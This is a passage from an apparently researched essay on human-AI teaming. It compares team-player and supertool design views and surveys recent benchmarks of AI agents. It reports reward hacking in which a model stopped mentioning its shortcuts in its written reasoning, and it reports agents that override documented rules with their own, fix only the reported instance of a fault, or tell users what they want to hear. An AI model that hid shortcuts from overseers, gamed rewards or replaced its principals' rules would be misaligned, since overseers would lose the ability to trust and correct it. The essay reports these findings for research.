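The AI players in the experiment therefore had almost none of the features that the team-player researchers ask for, yet the mixed teams beat the human teams. This is evidence against the view that a machine has to communicate well before it can help a team, although people in this game could at least see on a screen which vehicles had arrived.

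Afterwards, people rated how well their team shared knowledge and worked together. All-human teams averaged about 75 out of 100 and both kinds of mixed team averaged about 43, even though the all-human teams had performed worst. *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, presented in 2026, similarly found that human-only teams reported more mutual learning than teams with an AI member. These reports matter if students are meant to learn from one another, but McNeese and colleagues' results show why researchers shouldn't use them instead of measuring performance.

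### People and AI compared with the better of the two

According to MIT Sloan, the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The same researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis designed to keep itself up to date. Both papers report differences as *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

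| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average combination would outscore about 70% of people working alone, which is a substantial benefit. The negative figures mean that users would often have got a better result by leaving the whole job to one party, in many cases the AI.

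Tong gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A person who sees the AI's answer can correct it when it's wrong, but can also overrule it when it's right. For the pair to score four percentage points below the AI, people must have changed four more answers in every hundred from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even careful people could do this if they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

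*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people's oversight of AI, summarises how the 2024 findings varied around the average. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI. A person who is good at a task is probably also good at noticing when the AI gets it wrong. Combining the two also tended to reduce performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improve it on tasks that involved creating something.

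Some hoped that newer AI would remove the loss, and the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the 2026 update again found a loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. That range includes the 2024 figure, so the update doesn't show that the problem has got worse. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

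*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The study tested the hope that people help most in such cases.

These findings are evidence against the belief that a person and an AI will automatically do better together. We can learn much less from them about teaming design, because the experiments mainly test what happens when a person is given AI advice. Typically, the AI gives an answer and the person decides whether to accept it. The AI doesn't usually notice that the person is confused, and the person can't correct one part of its reasoning and leave it to finish the rest.

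Comparing a team with the better of its two members also requires a job that each member can do alone. In the hose task, neither the robot nor the operator could have scored anything alone. The National Academies committee had such jobs in mind when it defended the idea of a human-AI team. But it also wrote that an effective team "raises performance beyond that of either entity". By that standard, the average combination in the meta-analysis isn't an effective team, and effective teams may become harder to build as AI gets better at doing whole jobs alone.

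Few studies can show whether the person adds anything to what the AI does alone. Of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 include a measurement of the AI working alone. The other results can show that people did better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without them.

### Field experiments and newer reviews

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a workplace experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, worked on real product development problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

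The experiment is large and realistic, and the researchers preregistered their plans. Its title suggests that the AI replaced a teammate, and judging by the quality of the work, it apparently did. But a very good tool could have had the same effect. The experiment tested the effect of having AI, not of how the AI coordinated with people, which was the same in every condition. It also had no condition in which the AI worked alone.

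In medicine, combining answers from people and AI has improved accuracy without any teamwork between them. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* describes a method that pools diagnoses from physicians and five language models. Across 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians, the pooled answers were more accurate than those of individual physicians, individual models or groups of either. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

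The same reason supports letting the rescue robot and its operator check each other's footholds, but here neither party needed to observe, predict or direct the other. Closer contact might even have reduced the benefit. A physician who sees a model's diagnosis first and adopts it will repeat any mistake in it, and the pool will lose an independent opinion. Pooling works for a diagnosis because each party can produce a complete answer separately, which two people carrying a sofa together can't do.

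Reviews of the field have found many experiments but little evidence from long-term use. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, examined 133 studies, published between 2007 and 2024, in which people worked with fairly autonomous agents toward a shared goal. Most focused on topics such as assigning roles and building a shared understanding of the work, and few looked at how teams improve over a long period. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, cite an earlier review of 76 studies, most of them in laboratories. The theory of joint activity says that partners learn to predict each other through experience and that common ground keeps eroding as they work. The lack of long-term evidence is a particular problem for this theory because an experiment that lasts an afternoon can show only the beginning of either process.

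### What a fair test would compare

A fair test of teaming design would compare the same machine with and without support for interdependence. Researchers could build two versions of an updated software pilot that fly equally well and understand the same messages. Both would answer questions and follow instructions, but only one would also tell the photographer about a change of speed before the aircraft reached the target, warn the crew when it was having trouble, and let the navigator correct one part of the route without replacing the rest.

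A useful third version would send as many messages as the second, but at fixed times. If crews with the second version did better than those with the third, the researchers would know that the timing and content of the messages mattered, not just the number. If they did no better, a much simpler design would be enough.

The missions should include faults and changes of plan, because coordination takes time and may help only when something goes wrong. A test with only routine missions could make the better team player look slower. The researchers should also count the missions in which the software fails, and let crews work together for weeks if possible. Where the machine can do the whole job, they should measure how well it does alone, because a version that coordinates well may still be a poor choice if its crew does worse than the machine alone.

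Such an experiment would test a machine's features, but testing coactive design as a method would require a different experiment. Several engineering teams would need the same robot, budget and deadline, and researchers would randomly assign some of them to use the method. People who had not helped invent it would score the results. DARPA's 26 qualified teams might have been enough for a first attempt, if half of them had agreed to use an assigned method to design their robot's software.

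## How do current AI agents meet the ten challenges?

In 2004, Klein and his co-authors judged that no foreseeable machine could fully enter into the Basic Compact. They were thinking of systems like flight computers and planning programs. An AI agent of 2025 or 2026 is usually a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs, send messages and work through a job in hundreds of steps. It takes instructions in ordinary language and can explain itself the same way.

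Researchers have tested these agents mostly on programming and database work, where a computer can check the result. In most of the tests, another language model plays the user. This makes the tests easy to repeat, but a simulated user, unlike a person, doesn't get tired of answering questions. The results also become outdated quickly, and developers have already released successors to most of the models named here.

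### Understanding the other party

Challenges 2, 6 and 7 require a machine to model its partners, read their signals and negotiate goals with them. People who work together do some of this by developing shorthand, so a shape they first described in a sentence soon takes a word or two. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite two recent studies in which people and AI converged on shared terms. They warn that a model might do this just by repeating words, without sharing a plan with its partner. Their test therefore has a person and a model solve a puzzle together, so that a misunderstanding affects what they do as well as what they say. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the results matched established findings about pairs of people in some ways and clearly diverged from them in others.

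Noticing that information is missing is harder for a model. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it vague or contradicting it. One database question, for example, uses the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about the gaps. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

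| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
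| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse than they would in ordinary work. An agent had to resolve every gap to succeed, so one with a 60% chance of catching each of four gaps would catch all four only 13% of the time. The researchers also chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing, whereas in ordinary work many guesses turn out to be right. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a fairer measure, and it is still low for most models.

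Agents can't solve this by asking all their questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most of the gaps became visible only during the work, so an agent has to keep checking whether it still understands the job. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research by Shaikh and others, who found that language models make far fewer attempts than people to establish understanding and tend to carry on as if they already had it.

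In HiL-Bench, the simulated colleague knew the answers. Klein and his co-authors had imagined a harder case, in which a pilot doesn't foresee the effects of a choice and so can't tell the computer what to watch for. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark built around this kind of problem. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to add a module that retries payments. The records show that most of the payments that timed out had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent could work it out from the records.

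TiGanEval has 64 tasks with five requirements each. The user's first instruction covers at most two, and the agent can discover the rest from the project. When the instruction listed all five requirements, eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks at the first attempt. With the partial instruction, they completed between 3% and 28%. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64% to 11%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best with the partial instruction, fell from 81% to 28%.

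Agents do better if their developers tell them to be less literal. The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when the researchers told them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when they told them to treat it as complete. But completion rates were low even with the less literal prompt, so a better prompt solves only part of the problem.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions between real users and coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

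Conversation researchers use the term "repair" for sorting out a misunderstanding once people notice it. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), researchers asked five language models questions, some of which had no solution, and then challenged the models' answers in three ways. The models ranged from one that resisted almost every valid correction to one that easily accepted misleading ones. A user who doesn't know which kind of model they have can't tell what its agreement means. People may contribute to the problem too. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings if they believed their partner was an AI.

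There is less evidence on whether agents can negotiate goals. In HiL-Bench, 22% of the gaps were contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools but that named southern ones. Asking which the user meant is a first step toward negotiation. But the simulated colleague always had a single right answer ready. In a real negotiation, the user might have to give something up, and the agent would have to explain why.

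### Being understood

Challenges 3 and 5 require a machine to be predictable and to make its state and intentions obvious. Language models have an advantage over the A-320's flight computer, which deleted altitude limits without explanation. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can check it for plans they don't like. This works only if the reasoning matches what the model does.

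Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does. During training, a model sometimes finds shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly affected the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

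In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in its reasoning.

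This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained quite informative. But a developer who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it was working, because the model wrote less and less about cheating. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

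The case also complicates observability. Designers can add a display to a cockpit without changing how the autopilot flies, but the same training affects both what a language model does and how it describes what it does. Trying to improve one can therefore make the other worse. Cheng also points to a benchmark that measures how well models can control their written reasoning. If a model can do this easily, people have less cause to treat its reasoning as a reliable record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the benchmark existed, did better on it than any model current in October 2026.

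An agent can also be hard to understand without concealing anything. Trinh and colleagues found that agents often filled gaps with confident assumptions and produced plausible but wrong work. For example, a user who asked about quick pit stops would get a database query that looked finished, and would have to read the code to learn that the agent had chosen its own definition of "quick".

Experience with an agent doesn't necessarily make it predictable either. Someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 for database work might have learned that it usually asked when it needed information. On programming tasks, the same model asked about only a third of the gaps in its information, and about three-quarters of its questions didn't concern a gap.

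### Taking direction and keeping the compact

Challenges 1, 4 and 8 require a machine to keep the Basic Compact, respond to direction and treat plans as open to revision. Current agents follow complete instructions fairly well, as their results with TiGanEval's full instructions show, but they are harder to correct during a job.

When an agent's work failed in TiGanEval, the simulated user experienced one consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and reported it. The leading models fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next submission and another 15% in the one after, but did not fix the remaining 40% in either. In 84% of the unfixed cases, the same model had met the requirement when the instruction spelled it out, so it was usually able to do the work. Most often, the agent corrected the one instance the user reported but not the underlying rule. For example, it might correct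 one customer's double payment but leave the system able to charge the next customer twice.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models, including some small ones. In 21 of them, the agent ran a test that showed the fault but didn't change the relevant part of its work in any of its four submissions. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, which it defended. These agents had the information they needed, so better displays or more explanations from the user might not have helped.

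The timing of a correction also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points in the job. On a set of tasks that required agents to use various software tools, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The figures show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

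| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing data source or other input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned its real goal early did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal made no difference. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple limit on how much late information can help:

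V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the improvement in the chance of success if the information arrives at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If knowing the goal at the start would add 40 percentage points, and half the actions so far depended on the goal, then learning it now can add at most 20 points. The formula assumes the agent can't undo those actions, which is true of sending an email but usually not of writing a file.

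Late information can also disrupt work that might have succeeded without it. Agents that learned about an input 90% of the way through did worse than agents that never learned about it, though this result is uncertain because some of the groups were small. On programming tasks, learning about a missing rule or limit at the 90% point still raised success from 56% to 68%. Even so, a user can't rely on being able to redirect an agent at any time, and a stop button alone won't solve the problem.

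One possible remedy is to have the agent plan before it starts, as many coding tools allow. In TiGanEval, this didn't raise the completion rate of any of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested with it. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 3% of the tasks with or without a plan, while Kimi-K3's rate fell from 22% to 17% with planning and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 25% to 22%. The agents often stopped investigating too soon and then carried out an incomplete plan. An agent that has to keep renegotiating its plan with a knowledgeable user, as challenge 8 requires, might do better.

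HiL-Bench comes close to testing the Compact's requirement to signal trouble, because the agents couldn't do the job properly until they had filled the gaps. They signalled between 14% and 61% of the gaps, depending on the model and the type of task. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking about the right things. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one type of task also helped with the other.

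This is encouraging for the restricted types of Compact that Klein and his co-authors hoped for. A company could reasonably require and train its agents to ask before they choose between two plausible readings of an instruction. The 2004 judgment about the full Compact still fits the models in these tests, but one reason for it, that machines would struggle with language, has weakened. These agents can fail to look for a double charge even though they can discuss one fluently. After the first submission in TiGanEval, the leading models met at most 18% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user reported a problem.

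### Attention and its cost

Challenges 9 and 10 ask a machine to direct people's attention well and to keep the cost of coordination down. An agent that asks about everything would satisfy the Compact but be exhausting to work with. HiL-Bench therefore combines two measures into one score. Recall (R) is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that concerned a gap:

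Score = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, scores 14.5%. The highest score in the study was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on databases. The scoring is strict because a sensible question counts as irrelevant unless it's about a gap the researchers created, but a user with a deadline might be just as strict.

Agents also tend to ask at the wrong time. In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions during simulated office work, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first halfway through. If office work resembles the tool-use tasks, that is much too late for a question about the goal. Gulati and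 colleagues say GPT-5.2 asks too much. That seems harsh, because every task was missing something, although in some cases the gap was harmless.

Researchers have had some success in reducing the number of questions agents ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to favour questions that were relevant to a programming task and that the user could probably answer. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often left the results unchanged or made them worse.

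*CONTRA* (2026) describes software that helps a coding agent find possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. The researchers tried it with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It struck a better balance between asking too little and asking too much than the other methods they tested. Among those, the methods that left the decision to the model often missed necessary questions. This suggests that designers can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask without waiting for a better model.

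Questions also affect what users think of an agent. *Is That Clear?* points out that people can feel understood by an AI because of how an exchange is framed, not only because of its answer's content. An agent could therefore seem attentive by asking a well-phrased question without learning anything useful, and a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might not notice.

People also have to spend time checking what an agent delivers. TiGanEval gives a rough idea of this burden because its simulated user could receive up to four versions of the work. By the fourth version, the leading models had completed between 23% and 63% of the tasks, so even with the best model, the user would still not have acceptable work in more than a third of them. The benchmark doesn't measure how long the checking would take. It also makes faults look easy to discover, since the simulated user experiences a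 consequence whenever the work fails. A real shop owner might not find out about the double charges until customers complained.

Some of the effort of coordinating with models comes from how they converse. Poelitz and colleagues list several known habits that interfere with common ground, including writing overly long replies and leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching understanding. In human conversation, people usually try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker may offer a rough version and let the listener ask about whatever isn't clear. But when a model sends a long, polished answer to the wrong question, the person has to read all of it to find the misunderstanding.

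### Agents that work in groups

Companies could save people some of this checking by having agents review each other's work, but a group of agents may check less than a single agent does. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) with five of Anthropic's Claude models. A project manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts, one for each of eight other agents. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job.

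In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted, because catching that many cases would have cost about $1,445 per patient even if the program treated no one unnecessarily, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

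The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. So you can't predict how a team will behave on a new task from how the model behaves alone or how a team of its copies did on another task.

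To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' records of their work. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and they explained less of it in the news task. But the pattern fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else.

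This is much like the weakness of function allocation. The project manager's list assigned every part of the program to an agent, but it didn't assign anyone to check whether the whole program was safe. The agents mostly stayed within their assigned parts, which is often what a user wants. An agent that rewrites other people's work whenever it has a worry would cause different problems.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and to make one agent responsible for safety, with the authority to change any file. The document alone didn't lead agents to test more, though it seemed to make their decisions more cautious. The agent in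 charge of safety brought testing and repairs back to about the level of a single agent working alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, though a hospital manager might disagree. Still, the results suggest that designers can't assume that agents that behave well alone will make a good team. Designers need to decide who answers for the whole job, just as they would with a group of people.

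### What teaming researchers now write

Some researchers who study human-AI teaming are more willing to call a machine a partner than Klein and his co-authors were. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply Endsley's theory of team situation awareness to language-model agents, which they describe as active collaborators rather than passive tools. They think information systems research still treats AI too much as a tool, and they worry that people who do the same will underuse it.

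Lou and colleagues also name problems that the later experiments illustrate. People often struggle to state their goals, so an agent can't just be given the right ones. Agents may also tell users what they want to hear, giving them false confidence. And agents can't take full responsibility for a decision. Lou and colleagues present these problems as matters for research, and don't conclude that agents should go back to being tools.

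Poelitz and colleagues expect common ground to matter more as agents gain autonomy and work for longer without a person present, much as Johnson and Vera argued about machines in general. But they doubt that people and language models should aim for the mutual knowledge and beliefs that people share with each other. They prefer to treat successful coordination of actions as evidence of common ground. A designer could use this standard without deciding whether the model believes anything.

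Wang and colleagues say in their review that agents must remain under human supervision and pass complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. They also expect that agents could increasingly lead or coordinate teams. Both ideas require an agent to recognise which decisions are ambiguous. In HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 asked about roughly one gap in four, so a supervisor who relied on it to refer difficult decisions would not have heard about most of them.

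## What would the two views build differently?

Much of what the defenders of team players ask for is what anyone would want from a machine they rely on. For example, an AI agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions is both a poor teammate and a poor supertool. If all their demands were like this, the dispute would be about words, and engineers could safely ignore it. Engineers need to know whether the two sides would ever build different machines.

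### Shneiderman on the ten challenges

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman calls the ten challenges realistic. By his summary, they include making machines predictable, controllable and able to negotiate with people about goals. He doesn't reject any of them, but he seems to treat the list as showing how much a machine would have to do to deserve the word "teammate". He quotes its authors' remark that the challenges can serve as "cautionary tales".

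*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* also offers the list as a blueprint for designing and evaluating systems, which he doesn't mention. He describes the aim as machines as effective as human teammates, whereas Klein and his co-authors hoped at most for something like a young child or a novice.

Shneiderman mainly objects to designs that imitate people. The designers of one rescue robot wanted it to describe its video images to the operator in text messages. He points out that the images themselves would have given more detail, faster. His model of a good supertool is the Bloomberg Terminal, which more than 300,000 people in finance use at a cost of $20,000 a year each. It fills one or more large screens with data, in windows that stay in the same place so that users know where to look.

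Klein and his co-authors had a similar concern. They distinguished AI that emulates human abilities from AI that extends them, and said that all ten challenges are close to the boundary between the two. *Book Review* (2022), from HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers, describes much the same distinction in Shneiderman's book, which contrasts the "science goals" of making software behave like a person with the "innovation goals" that he prefers.

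### What both sides ask for

Shneiderman wants automation to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Coactive design asks for observability, predictability and directability, which is nearly the same list. The prescriptions that follow from the two lists also overlap:

| Shared aim | Team-player researchers | Shneiderman |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state | Show what the machine is doing and will do next | Control centres, previews of actions |
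| Predictable behaviour | No unexplained changes, explicit limits on what an agent may do | Predictive displays, consistent controls |
| Easy correction | Let people change one part of a solution and keep the rest | Sliders, actions that are easy to reverse |
| Human responsibility | A person in charge of the team | Audit trails that let people trace an error |

The HFES reviewer found many of Shneiderman's points familiar because human factors researchers, including Billings and Sarter, had been making them for 40 years. The reviewer also wished Shneiderman had cited more of the field's recent research.

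The two views agree about visible state only up to a point. Klein and his co-authors warned that a shared display probably wouldn't be enough to keep people coordinated. The brigade commander in their Army example had an excellent display but couldn't tell whether his staff officer had looked at it. A Bloomberg Terminal suits a trader who sits in front of it all day, but someone who spends the day walking between rooms could miss a warning on even the best screen. A machine that can't detect that the warning was missed won't do anything about it.

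### Where the designs differ

Shneiderman's three requirements all concern what the user can do with the machine. The two sides would build different things because the theory of joint activity also requires the machine to observe its user, anticipate their actions and sometimes try to change those actions.

In 1997, Shneiderman opposed agents that take the initiative based on what they know about a user's interests. He is now more open to software that guesses. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, an email to his discussion group, Shneiderman (2026) proposes that people begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with a control panel of menus, sliders and check boxes. The panel would also show them options they might not know about, such as the 25 styles built into ChatGPT. AI could set the defaults, adjust for context and make recommendations.

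Software has to guess what the user wants to choose a good default, so this design includes a modest model of the user. But it presents the guess as a setting that the user can see and change, whereas a team player might act on the same guess before anyone asks.

The two sides also differ about interruptions, but not in the way one might expect. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank the ways in which a machine can assert itself, from weakest to strongest:

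1. It does nothing.
2. It displays information without marking any of it as important.
3. It highlights what seems important.
4. It recommends something, or filters out what seems irrelevant.
5. It interrupts and requires an acknowledgement.
6. It stops the user's work until some condition is met.
7. It takes control.

A machine that interrupts the way a colleague would is at level 5. The interlocks Shneiderman recommends, which prevent people from making irreversible errors, are at level 6. So a supertool can be more forceful than a team player. But the designer of an interlock decides in advance when it will act, and users can learn the rule, whereas a team player has to judge during the work whether a message is worth the disruption.

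An interlock can also block an instruction, but the user can't argue with it. A team player could instead explain what is wrong with the instruction, then carry it out if the user insists. Jalaeian and colleagues want machines to give way like this. Their example of one that didn't is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

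The two views differ most on negotiating goals. Shneiderman holds that only people have intentions, so a machine has no goals of its own to negotiate for. He would give the user a slider for weighing one goal against another. Klein and his co-authors wanted the machine to represent the goals itself and suggest changes to them. A program can record what an instruction is for without wanting anything, so this needn't be a disagreement about minds.

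### Scheduling operating theatres

Suppose a hospital has eight operating theatres and an AI agent that schedules them. The theatre manager is responsible for the day's list. At 11 a.m. an operation in theatre 3 is running 90 minutes late, the surgeon has to leave by five, and the recovery ward may run out of beds in the afternoon.

Both designs share a good deal. The manager sees all eight theatres on a timeline, with a range of likely finishing times for each operation. She can fix some operations in place and ask the agent to rearrange the others. An interlock stops anyone from booking a surgeon into two theatres at once, and a log records every change and who approved it or set the rule that allowed it. These are the features that differ:

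| Event | Supertool | Team player |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre 3 runs late | Updates the timeline, and offers new schedules when the manager asks | Prepares a new schedule unasked, and moves start times by up to 15 minutes under a rule she has set |
| The recovery ward may run out of beds | Marks the likely shortage on the timeline | Estimates whether she knows, and interrupts her if she probably doesn't |
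| She moves a diabetic patient, who has been fasting, to the end of the day | Shows the hours of fasting, and allows the move unless a fixed rule forbids it | Asks her to reconsider, says why, and makes the move if she insists |
| The surgeon wants to leave by five and the manager wants no cancellations | Shows the cost of each choice and lets her set the balance | Asks what each request is for and proposes a schedule that serves both |

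The bed shortage shows why a model of the user might be worth having. Suppose the shortage has a 10% chance of happening and would waste 60 minutes of theatre time, and an interruption costs the manager the equivalent of two minutes. Let *k* be the probability that she already knows and is dealing with it. Interrupting her is worthwhile if

0.10 × (1 − *k*) × 60 > 2

which is true when *k* is less than two-thirds. An ordinary alarm takes no account of *k*. It will go off when she has just telephoned the recovery ward about the beds, and if the designers make it less sensitive to avoid this, it may stay silent when she has heard nothing.

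But the agent can only estimate *k*. It might put *k* at 80% because she opened the warning, when she actually opened it by accident while looking for something else. It would then keep quiet about a shortage she knows nothing about. Opening a message is poor evidence of having understood it, which is also the weakness of Clark's ladder.

The supertool typically fails when nobody looks at it. At 3:30 p.m. the timeline in the manager's office clearly shows the bed shortage, but she is in a corridor dealing with an emergency admission. By four, patients who should be in recovery are still in the theatres, so the next operations can't start. An investigator would find that the display was accurate and that the manager was free to act on it.

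The team player fails in a less obvious way. After the agent has raised sensible objections for some months, the manager comes to treat its silence as approval. She then approves a schedule that depends on a piece of equipment away for repair. The repair isn't in any record the agent can read, so it doesn't object, and she doesn't check. Klein and colleagues kept finding people who made the same mistake by taking a colleague's silence as confirmation.

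The agent could also do harm by objecting. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI used in decisions, reports that fluent systems often gain people's trust without improving the decisions. A well-phrased reason for not moving the diabetic patient might persuade the manager to drop a plan that was right, perhaps one based on something a nurse had told her that the agent didn't know.

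Designers can reduce either risk, but only by borrowing from the other view. The supertool could send its warning to the manager's phone and repeat it more urgently if she didn't respond, which is a simple form of attention management. The team player could show every schedule beside a list of what it had checked, with "equipment repairs" marked as unknown. Shneiderman would probably recognise that list as part of a control panel.

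### Requirements without the metaphor

Several people have tried to avoid choosing between the words. In the McCarthy exchange, Rayo proposed that joint activity is a better guide to design than either word, and his group has since turned that idea into advice for engineers. Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) drew up ten requirements for machines and called the list partial and preliminary. After reviewing 120 articles and collecting comments from practitioners, the group published fourteen heuristics for designing and checking a system.

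Most of the fourteen heuristics concern displays. For example, a display should put data in context, because a heart-rate alarm that matters for most patients may go off constantly for a marathon runner with a low resting heart rate. It should also show the big picture and the details together, explain how the machine reaches its outputs, and make clear which mode the machine is in. Another is that people must have time to step in, because otherwise the organisation will hold them responsible for actions they can't control.

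One heuristic departs from the Basic Compact, which requires an agent to signal when it can no longer do its part. Jalaeian and colleagues say that automation can't reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong, so the display has to let people detect the error. If mud on a self-driving car's sensors makes a clear road look full of obstacles, the car may report no fault. Someone who can see both the road and the car's interpretation of it may notice the mismatch. The same approach would have helped the theatre manager, because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting what it has missed.

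However, none of the heuristics requires the machine to model its user, read the user's signals or negotiate a goal. Jalaeian and colleagues write that machines should work as "team players", but Shneiderman could adopt nearly all of their advice. Practitioners have used the heuristics to evaluate existing technologies. In the second round, thirteen practitioners scored two technologies each. Their comments helped clarify the wording. Nobody has yet shown that designers who follow the heuristics produce better systems, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for research on this.

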